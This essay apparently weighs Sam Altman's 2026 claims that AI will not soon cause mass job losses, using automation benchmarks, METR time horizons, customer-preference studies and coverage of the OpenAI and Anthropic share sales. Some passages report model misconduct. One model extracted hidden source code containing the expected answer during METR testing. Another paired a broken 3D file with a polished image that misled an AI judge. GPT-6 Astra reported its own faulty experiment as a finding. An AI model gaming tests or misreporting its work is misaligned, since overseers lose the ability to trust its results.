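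Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

| Results from | Leading model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

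The first figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which described the agents as performing "near the floor". The middle two come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale Labs. In July the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's result as 16.1 per cent, which differs from the center's figure by less than one project. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the latest score from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

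Altman's description fitted the evidence available to him in May, when agents failed more than nine in ten of these projects. It fits less well now, because the leading score has doubled about every three months. That pace cannot continue, since two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent.

Some of the rise came from better equipment for the agents. In the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, which opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back. Employers can buy the same equipment, so the gain is real, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the equipment from improvement in the models.

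A pass-or-fail score can also jump when the work improves only moderately. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will reject it if any part is bad. If an agent gets each part right 69 per cent of the time, it completes about 2.5 per cent of projects (0.69 to the tenth power). At 83 per cent it completes about 16 per cent, and at 91.5 per cent about 41 per cent. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why a score near zero is a poor measure of how close an agent is to succeeding.

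A high score would still not mean that AI could do the job of a designer or analyst. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and GDPval and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show this. Somebody has already agreed the brief with the client and collected the files. The mix of projects also leans towards design and media, and has little in common with the work of a junior lawyer or support agent.

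The test offers some direct evidence on supervision. As models improved, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, while the human evaluators gave it 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture to go with it. To catch this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same computer skills that the agents lacked.

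That supports Altman's claim, since a firm that left both the work and the checking to AI in mid-2026 would have accepted a lot of bad work. But the critic agent improved the results, so AI could already do some useful supervising.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than people.

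To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. A simple version is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the horizon and *b* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the AI model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a 40-hour task, 80 per cent on a ten-hour task and 95 per cent on a task of about two hours. An employer who can tolerate only one failure in 20 could therefore use this model only for tasks of about two hours or less, far below its 40-hour horizon.

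*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It published an update with longer tasks on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

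These numbers are consistent. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. METR's reading for o3 came 17 months before GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, so each doubling took a little under four months. If Altman meant that models could not carry out long tasks at all, his claim was already out of date for well-specified software work when he made it.

He more likely had ordinary office work in mind, and METR warns against applying its numbers to that. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people it times know the project about as well as a new hire or contractor would, so they take longer than regular staff. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study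 no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the objection to the kind of task METR uses still applies.

Task length may be the wrong thing to measure outside programming. When the Center for AI Safety sorted its freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models did no worse on the long ones. They could finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This is the jaggedness Altman described, though the "long-term" half of his description seems less important.

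Models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A manager would face the same problem without METR's reviewers, and would need someone who understood the work well enough to notice the cheating.

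In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the exponential charts badly mislead people about real work. He compares data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies with projections of METR's measure for the same models. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a projected horizon of a full working week would correspond to an internal figure of a little over an hour.

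Naam is criticising extrapolations that METR did not make, and staff at AI companies probably don't give models a representative sample of their work. But a 33-fold gap is too large for that alone to explain. These companies have the best models and the most practice in using them, so a typical employer in Sydney is unlikely to do better.

### Work with no answer key

Models learn to program and do mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show and people may disagree about it. Models should therefore improve faster on work that a computer can check quickly, and most of the evidence from the second half of 2026 fits that expectation.

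*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

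In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested models on his own tasks, and they failed all of them. By October, Epoch had assembled a larger set of its regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and scored the models by the standards it applied to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

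However, Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An experienced researcher would probably have spotted the mistake in minutes, but someone who read only the finished report might have believed the finding.

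Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran the test again with newer models, and none met the standard for an employee.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes milder failures of judgement. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched 35 major works, designed and wrote a website, and used other agents to check the facts. Mollick found no major errors and thought the result would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick had to point out each problem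 himself, after which the model fixed it within minutes. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are harder to pin down because they are seldom obvious mistakes or invented facts.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. He welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

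These tests leave little doubt that models do worse on open-ended work than on checkable work. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because nobody has measured both kinds of work on the same scale over time. Time horizons have lengthened enormously, while METR's staff still found no AI-designed test useful. That may mean the gap is widening, but the count of useful designs would stay at zero even if the designs improved from hopeless to nearly good enough, just as agents scored close to zero on freelance projects in 2025. In Epoch's tests, models went from failing everything to meeting about two-thirds of the requirements in eight months, although the tasks and scoring changed in between.

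The Remote Labor Index also doesn't fit neatly into this division. No program can reliably judge its projects, so people still judge them, yet the leading score has risen more than sixteenfold. The projects do have clear briefs. Models may therefore depend less on automatic checking than on someone having decided what the work should be, and training may be spreading from checkable work to similar kinds of work. If so, the gap protects jobs less securely than it appears to.

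### One engineer where there might have been a team

Altman's point about supervision does not settle how many supervisors an employer needs. Suppose a team of six at a software company would take a year, or 72 person-months, to move an old program into a newer programming language. If one engineer supervising AI agents does it in four months, and colleagues contribute another eight person-months, the labour needed falls by five-sixths, to 12 person-months.

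This invented case fits Altman's description because a person still decides what to build and when it is good enough. But that is little reassurance about jobs, since a person would still supervise if the project employed one engineer instead of six. Altman said that people who use models well "can do an amazing amount of work". Whether this raises or lowers the number of programmers depends on how much more software customers want, as with the contract reviewers in the previous section.

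Rewrites are unusually favourable to AI, however. The old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results, which isn't possible with a new product. Few companies would pay six people for a year to replace software that already works, so if one engineer couldn't do the rewrite with AI, it may often not happen at all, and in those cases AI adds work without eliminating anyone's job.

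Agents may also need less supervision than they used to. Silas Alberti is a research executive at Cognition, whose AI software engineer, Devin, takes on jobs such as moving old code to new systems. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he called Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's endorsement on the seller's website, so it should be discounted. But the change he describes, from watching an agent work to checking its work in the morning, would let each supervisor look after many more agents.

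### Whether a forecast can rest on this weakness

A weakness in AI can protect jobs for years and then quite suddenly stop protecting them, because checking AI's work takes time. The table assumes a project that takes an employee ten hours. Briefing an AI agent and checking its work takes three hours, and if the result is unacceptable, the employee does the project from scratch. The table uses three of the leading scores on the Remote Labor Index and a hypothetical score of 90 per cent.

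| Share of AI attempts that are acceptable | Average human hours per project |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10 |
| 2.5% | 12.8 |
| 15.8% | 11.4 |
| 41.3% | 8.9 |
| 90% | 4.0 |

If the AI's success rate is below 30 per cent, using it wastes time. A firm would give up, keep its staff, and perhaps conclude that the technology was overrated. At 41 per cent, AI saves a little labour, and at 90 per cent it saves 60 per cent, even though a person still briefs the agent and checks every project. The threshold depends on the invented hours, and real firms can often repair a bad draft instead of discarding it, so they would benefit at a lower success rate. But Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact has been small so far for much the same reason, since work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix each mistake.

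On this view, the absence of large job losses in May 2026 was to be expected, because agents failed more than 90 per cent of whole projects. It was weak evidence of what would happen once they failed only half of them.

Developers are working hard on the remaining weakness. OpenAI promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on professional work in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. Epoch tested the model the following month and found its judgement still lacking. Altman also expects the weakness to shrink. In the CNBC interview he imagined a constantly running AI that read every document and message at OpenAI, understood his goals and advised him on what to do. Such an AI would be doing something very close to the long-term supervision of complex work that he had just given as a reason for optimism.

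AI may also be speeding up its own development. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't assess the estimate properly. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

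Faster progress in general would not necessarily improve models' judgement. In the past year, models have become far better at mathematics and programming without becoming reliable at detecting when their own experiment is broken or their website is dull. If reinforcement learning needs answers that a computer can check, this weakness could persist for several more generations of models. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning has this limit, and the jump in freelance scores is a reason to doubt it.

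Altman's "much longer" is therefore a guess. AI's uneven ability is a good explanation of why it had not caused a jobs apocalypse by May 2026 and a fair reason to expect none within a year or so, but it can't support the undated forecast he gave in Sydney. It also protects people in their first jobs much less than other workers, because the models still fail mostly at deciding what to do, judging whether a result makes sense and knowing what a client will like, and employers seldom leave those decisions to someone new to work.

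## Whether people still want to deal with people

Altman's other explanation for the missing job losses would hold even if AI could do everything well. He told Comyn that he had briefly let an AI write his emails, text messages and posts on Slack, a workplace chat service. He found it "surprisingly dehumanising to watch", Morrissey reports. According to Commonwealth Bank, he said personal communication took up a huge amount of his time, but he couldn't imagine handing it to an AI "anytime soon".

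If most people feel the same way, the human part of work could protect jobs even after AI can do them as well as a person. But the trial shows only that one sender, Altman, disliked having AI reply for him. He is not quoted on whether the recipients noticed or minded. His messages also matter to recipients partly because he wrote them, which is seldom true of a junior analyst's messages. And Altman can decide how to spend his time, whereas a junior analyst keeps a job only if someone else is willing to pay for it.

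Altman's reaction may not be typical either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom judged nine of 45 everyday and work tasks. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health care or professional work, so Altman balked at something that others hand over fairly readily. However, they were judging imagined tasks, while he had watched an AI do a real one. They also wanted less automation where they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling, which is close to what he described.

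On CNBC a week later, Altman claimed more broadly that customers want to talk to a person at the company, that people want to work with other people, and that most people don't want to watch an AI-generated creator. Each of these preferences could exist without the others, and each would protect different jobs.

### What customers say and what they do

Most customers say they want to deal with a person. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner (2026), 87 per cent said companies that use generative AI for customer service must offer a way to reach a human, though half also said AI made service easier. In a survey of 503 consumers by Metrigy, another research company, 80 per cent said they would prefer a human even if an AI agent was certain to solve their problem.

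The software company Verint found customers more flexible. Ballard reports in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* that 69 per cent of customers who preferred human agents said they would switch to automated service if it could fully resolve their issue. Verint sells such automation, but the two results are compatible, because someone can prefer a person and still use the machine when it works and there is no queue.

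In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested whether its customers prefer dealing with people. It randomly divided 647 customer service workers into a group that answered every chat and a group that supervised an AI on some standard requests. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the resulting 680,676 chats. On requests simple enough for the AI, using it lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

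Customers rated chats that the AI finished alone 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, yet they were no more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem within a week. These chats were also about 48 per cent shorter. (Wang and colleagues put the figure at 65 per cent, but their estimate is in logarithms and has to be converted.) The researchers suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated. Only 17 per cent of all chats received a rating, and the AI is now more than two years old, but this is evidence that customers can prefer human service even when the AI solves the problem.

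Alibaba nevertheless gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. It had little reason not to, because the AI handled only a small share of requests, the workers it relieved of those requests earned slightly better ratings on their other chats, and the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. Customers' preference for dealing with people protects jobs only if ignoring it hurts the employer.

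### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

People can be much less willing to deal with a chatbot when they are told it is one. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient staff when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, but disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on a Chinese freight platform whose voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 per cent.

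Tannenbaum found no sales penalty in his own trial, which ran from May to September 2026. On 20 websites with staffed chat, he randomly offered visitors either the site's human staff or an AI that said it was an AI. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26 per cent of those offered the AI and 11.20 per cent of those offered staff went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Each AI conversation cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with staff.

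That result is less persuasive because Tannenbaum's company makes the AI. The comparison also leaves out anyone who saw the word "AI" and never started a conversation. Borrowers, lorry drivers and online shoppers were doing different things, and each of the three experiments measured a different response, so together they don't show a penalty shrinking from 80 per cent to nothing.

Customers may also buy as much from an AI but enjoy it less. Gradient Labs, which sells AI support agents, reported that customers rated the agents above human teams only when they didn't know the agents were AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Customers Rate AI Support Higher When They Don't Know It's AI*. But better service can outweigh this bias. In experiments described in University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), people rated bots lower than humans for equally good service, but not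 when the bot was far faster than a person.

### Choosing the machine

The best evidence against Altman comes from job interviews. A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned its 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that said at the start that it was an AI, or a choice between the two. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that 78 per cent of those given the choice picked the AI.

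Applicants interviewed by Anna received job offers 9.73 per cent of the time, compared with 8.70 per cent for those interviewed by humans. They were about as satisfied, though they found the conversation less natural, and were roughly half as likely to report gender discrimination. Only 5 per cent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

The 78 per cent who chose the AI may have had reasons other than a general preference for machines. The AI let them book an interview sooner, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so convenience may have mattered. They also had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human, and may have expected a human interviewer to be harder to impress. The applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the final decision in every case.

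Applicants to other employers may be less willing to be interviewed by AI. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview and only 1,108 completed it. But they did not offer a human interview for comparison, and the AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, which is long enough to make many people drop out.

People sometimes prefer a machine because it is not a person. *Human or Robot?* (2025) cites research in which customers making embarrassing purchases preferred robots because they felt less judged. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), almost 1,900 participants were, on average, more comfortable sharing their feelings with a chatbot than with a human partner. The difference was modest, and those who chose a human expected better support from one. But if Altman's argument is right, emotional support should be among the least likely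 areas for people to prefer AI.

### Colleagues

Altman's trial fits his claim about colleagues best, since people use Slack mainly to talk to colleagues. But there is less experimental evidence for this claim than for the other two. Wheeler and colleagues cite research by Shao and colleagues on 844 tasks in 104 American professions, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary. But wanting to keep control of one's own work is different from wanting human colleagues.

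In the field experiments, people reacted in mixed ways when AI did part of a colleague's job. The recruiters in the Philippines expected the AI to interview badly, yet they gave higher scores to the applicants it interviewed than to those they interviewed themselves. At Alibaba, workers who took over chats after an algorithm detected an angry customer sent fewer messages and showed less initiative than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Working with AI can evidently be unpleasant, but neither result shows that a team would rather hire a junior than use an AI agent.

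Even a strong preference for working with people might not save a junior employee's job. The colleagues who would miss the junior seldom control the budget, and a manager who does would have to justify the salary partly by arguing that having more people around makes the office more pleasant.

### Audiences and creators

Experiments have long supported Altman's claim about creators. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people saw the same paintings with different labels. They liked the paintings less, and found them less beautiful and profound, when the label said AI had made them, even when they said they could not tell AI paintings from human ones. Researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines, and explain them by the value people place on effort and on a connection with the maker.

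*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether this preference holds when people spend money. Its three studies had 1,025 participants, some of whom designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Another AI instructed the same agent without human help, so the people and the AI competed on ideas rather than programming.

Buyers stated the most they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their maximum. Under this rule, buyers gain nothing by understating or exaggerating what a game is worth to them. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by human amateurs. In a later study, buyers also offered more for the AI's games than for those by professionals from creative industries.

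Telling buyers who had designed each game made no significant difference to the AI's advantage, even though they remembered the label correctly for 93 per cent of the games. The advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. It surprised the professional designers, who had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents before they saw its ideas.

These results need not contradict the studies of paintings. People judging whether a painting is profound may care who made it and why, while a person playing a game for a minute mostly wants to have fun. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to mid-level creative jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where stars dominate and fans follow a particular person. Altman was talking about creators whose audiences "want to know about the person behind it". He may well be right about them, but people who draw icons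 or write product descriptions don't have that kind of audience.

### Customer service as a test

Customer service is the natural test of Altman's explanation, because he said in 2025 that this work was already gone. Most American call-centre jobs have survived, and the Philippine applicants were competing for entry-level customer service posts at 43 client companies, including 23 of the Fortune 500.

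But this survival has little to do with a preference for people. The economist Torsten Slok attributed the American figures to higher demand caused by cheaper calls. Commonwealth Bank restored its 45 jobs after staff said calls were rising, not falling. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) reports that Klarna, which rehired some of its human agents, found that it still needed experts for complicated cases. (The title means "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but that number began as the company's estimate of how many agents' work its AI was doing.) Customers may have been unhappy in all these cases, but a bot that could not solve their problems would have annoyed them whatever they thought of machines.

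Companies can also meet this preference with far fewer staff. Gartner's customers wanted a way to reach a person, which doesn't require a person to answer every call. At Alibaba in 2024, human workers took over 65 per cent of the chats that the AI started. Suppose a company with 100 agents lets an AI try every request first, people take over at that rate, and takeovers last as long as ordinary chats. The company would still need about 65 agents. If the AI improved and only 20 per cent of chats needed a person, it would need 20, and every customer who wanted a human would still get one.

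Jobs can disappear even if a human handles every case. The cosmetics company L'Oréal kept its advisers and gave them an AI tool that cut their time per case by 64 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). To issue a discount code, an adviser used to spend about ten minutes going through 15 screens, and now types a request. If that 64 per cent saving applied to all their work and the number of cases stayed the same, the advisers could do it in 36 per cent of the hours.

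A fairer test of Altman's explanation would be how many companies keep their human staff when their AI already works as well. If Tannenbaum's figures are roughly right, this can now be tested with the human chat teams at some online shops.

### Paying more for a person

Human service usually costs more than AI service, so whether people choose it depends on how strongly they prefer dealing with a person. Let *h* be the extra amount a customer would pay to deal with a person, *p* how much more the human service costs, and *q* how many dollars more the AI service is worth to the customer in other respects. The customer chooses the person only if *h* is greater than *p* + *q*. For example, if the human service costs $10 and the AI service costs $2, *h* must be greater than $8 + *q*.

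| | Price difference (*p*) | AI's advantage in quality (*q*) | *h* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI often fails | $8 | −$7 | $1 |
| The AI is as good as a person | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| The AI is better | $8 | $3 | $11 |

A customer who values human contact at $2 chooses the person in the first case and the AI in the other two, even though their taste hasn't changed. Customers' loyalty to human staff while AI was unreliable is therefore weak evidence of what they will do once it is good.

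Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. They accepted automation in about 30 per cent of the occupations with AI as it was, and in 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. In the abstract reprinted by *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley distinguish doubts about performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist.

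The other 42 per cent, where people said no even to a better and cheaper machine, gives Altman's claim some support. But they were giving an opinion without having to pay the higher price of a human. Almost all of them also approved of AI as a tool that helps human workers, and L'Oréal's advisers show how much labour such a tool can save.

Some customers will certainly pay for human service. *Human or Robot?* cites research in which customers wanted robots less in luxury settings than in ordinary ones, partly because they enjoyed feeling superior to the person serving them. That motive is less flattering than Altman's version of the human part of work, but the preference could support jobs in expensive hotels and shops. It seems less likely to support a large number of junior office jobs.

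### Jobs that customers never see

The main weakness in Altman's argument is that a preference for dealing with people protects mainly the workers customers deal with. He was explaining why AI had not eliminated more entry-level office jobs, but many of those jobs involve little contact with customers. A law firm's client may insist on a human lawyer, but will usually mean the partner who gives the advice. The client doesn't know which paralegal checked the documents, and may be pleased to stop paying for the paralegal's hours. A bank's customer may want to discuss a mortgage with a person but not care whether a person or a program prepared the spreadsheet.

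The same preference could make things worse for beginners. If clients pay for time with senior staff, a firm has a reason to let AI do the preparation so that its seniors can see more clients. Juniors would then lose the work that used to train them for senior roles.

Support agents and receptionists deal with the public, but this has not clearly protected the youngest of them. In the American payroll records, young workers also fell behind in jobs that are exposed to AI but must be done in person, including bank teller and receptionist. If a preference for dealing with people were strong enough to save entry-level jobs, it should have shown up there.

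Employers could respond by moving junior staff into jobs dealing with customers, as National Australia Bank says it has done with some of its staff. But a bank needs only a limited number of people to greet customers, and someone who trained as an analyst may not want that job.

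## How the remarks were received, and whether the share sale explains them

Much of the response to the Sydney interview was about Altman's motives rather than his argument. On the same day, Fortune linked his softer tone, and a similar change at Anthropic, to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but Anthropic's executives resumed warning about job losses while they were preparing their IPO, and investors then bought a record amount of the company's shares.

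### Agreement, mockery and a complaint that he was too late

Business leaders who agreed with Altman mostly cited history. According to Rogelberg, David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, had recently argued in the New York Times that the United States has always created new jobs after a disruption. He noted that civilian employment had grown 145 per cent since 1962 and that data centre construction had added 200,000 jobs since 2022. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expected Solomon to be right because automation makes services cheaper, so people buy more of them.

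A larger population accounts for much of the growth since 1962, and the figure can't show whether AI will have the same effect as earlier technology. Both men also gain from confidence in AI, since investment banks earn fees from share sales and Levie sells business software. Anyone who dismisses Altman's claim because of his interests has as much reason to be wary of theirs.

Job adverts gave the optimists some support. Axios reported that week that openings for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed had risen more than 18 per cent in a year, while all openings had fallen 4.3 per cent. This counts against the expectation that programmers would lose their jobs first, though the figure does not separate junior posts from senior ones. But Rogelberg's article also reported that technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by May 2026, nearly as many as the 124,000 in all of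 2025.

The most surprising support came two months later from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, McCrory wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Like Altman on CNBC, he attributed this to the models' uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's list in which Claude handled every task.

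Gizmodo's writer was not persuaded that Altman had learned anything. *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take* recalls that he said in 2015, "My job is to help people destroy jobs", and that he had recently expected AI to handle 40 per cent of work tasks soon. The article suggests that his warnings had attracted investors who wanted a share in a machine that replaces labour, and had helped him argue that only his team should control it. It jokes that the best time to correct the record was on the way to an IPO.

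The article leaves out that Altman also used to say people would find new jobs, so his reversal looks larger than it was. Its criticism of OpenAI's business is harder to rebut, because the company will keep selling AI to employers who hope to manage with fewer people, whatever Altman thinks about jobs.

*Altman Walked Back the Apocalypse Too Late*, an essay in the online newsletter Loop of Thought, accepts that Altman may now be right but complains that the damage was already done. The writer argues that executives put the earlier forecasts of job losses into budgets and hiring plans before anyone knew whether the software worked. The forecasts also gave managers a respectable name for cuts they already wanted: "A layoff sounds crude. An AI transformation sounds inevitable." In the writer's account, junior staff suffered most, because training them looks like waste on a spreadsheet.

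The essay relies on its writer's experience of such meetings and gives no figures, but it is consistent with how early junior employment began to fall behind at American firms that adopted AI. If some employers were acting on a prediction, people who made alarming forecasts helped cause a little of what they forecast. Altman would bear only part of the blame, since Amodei's forecasts about junior staff were much more specific.

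A forecast about the whole economy resolves very little for unions. The Finance Sector Union's disputes with Commonwealth Bank were about particular cuts, and a bank can move 100 jobs abroad or replace them with a faulty bot whether or not a jobs apocalypse is coming. The economist John Quiggin saw no apocalypse but was scathing about employers who used AI as an excuse.

### How much of the IPO theory Fortune argued

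The theory comes mainly from the headline of Rogelberg's article, which describes Altman and Amodei as walking back their prophecies "as they eye blockbuster IPOs". The article itself has one sentence on the subject, saying that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public in 2026, each at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion.

Only the word "as" in Rogelberg's article suggests that these plans caused the change of tone. She does not say so outright, quotes nobody who thinks so, and does not explain why investors would prefer the new message. Most of the article gives reasons to believe that message, including Solomon's history and the Yale Budget Lab's finding that the mix of occupations had barely changed.

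She also makes Amodei's change of mind look bigger than it was by writing that he once claimed AI could eliminate 50 per cent of white-collar jobs. He actually told Axios in May 2025 that it could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent, within one to five years. In January 2026 he went further in one respect, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might leave a lasting underclass of people without work or on very low pay.

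Amodei made the softer remarks on 5 May 2026, when he appeared in New York beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people do the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. Rogelberg quotes this but leaves out his warning. According to Lichtenberg, who was there, Amodei added that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining the economy so hard might cause a "big disruption". He also said that companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the resources they had, which takes creativity.

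Lichtenberg, writing for the same magazine three weeks before Rogelberg, offered two explanations for the new tone and did not mention an IPO. Amodei might have changed his view because of new evidence, or his talk of a "bloodbath" might have become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and facing regulators.

### Axios saw the companies moving apart

In the same week as Rogelberg's article, Axios described almost the opposite pattern, with the two companies "splitting into warring camps". Its evidence was Chris Olah's speech at the Vatican on 25 May, the day before Altman's interview. Rogelberg had relied on what Amodei said on 5 May and did not mention Olah, and Axios did not mention Amodei's softer remarks, so each article left out evidence against its own account.

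Olah was presenting Pope Leo's encyclical on AI alongside the pope, and this part of his speech was mainly about what rich countries owe to the poor. In the Vatican's text, "our duty to the global poor" is the first of three questions on which he wanted the Church's help (Olah, 2026). He said there was a real possibility that AI would displace labour at very large scale, and that "if that happens" supporting the displaced workers would be a moral imperative of historic proportions. He gave no date or probability.

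Altman could have agreed with all of it, since he had also called the risk real. The two men differed greatly in emphasis, but someone who thinks the chance of mass displacement is 15 per cent could honestly have given either speech.

Olah also raised the question of motive, a week before his company applied to sell shares. According to Reuters, he said that companies like his work under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with the interests of society.

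### What happened to the two share sales

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. David Faber asked Altman about it on CNBC that afternoon. Altman replied that going public was "a financing event" and that OpenAI was not focused on the timing. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own confidential filing a week later. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion, somewhat below the $1 trillion in Rogelberg's article.

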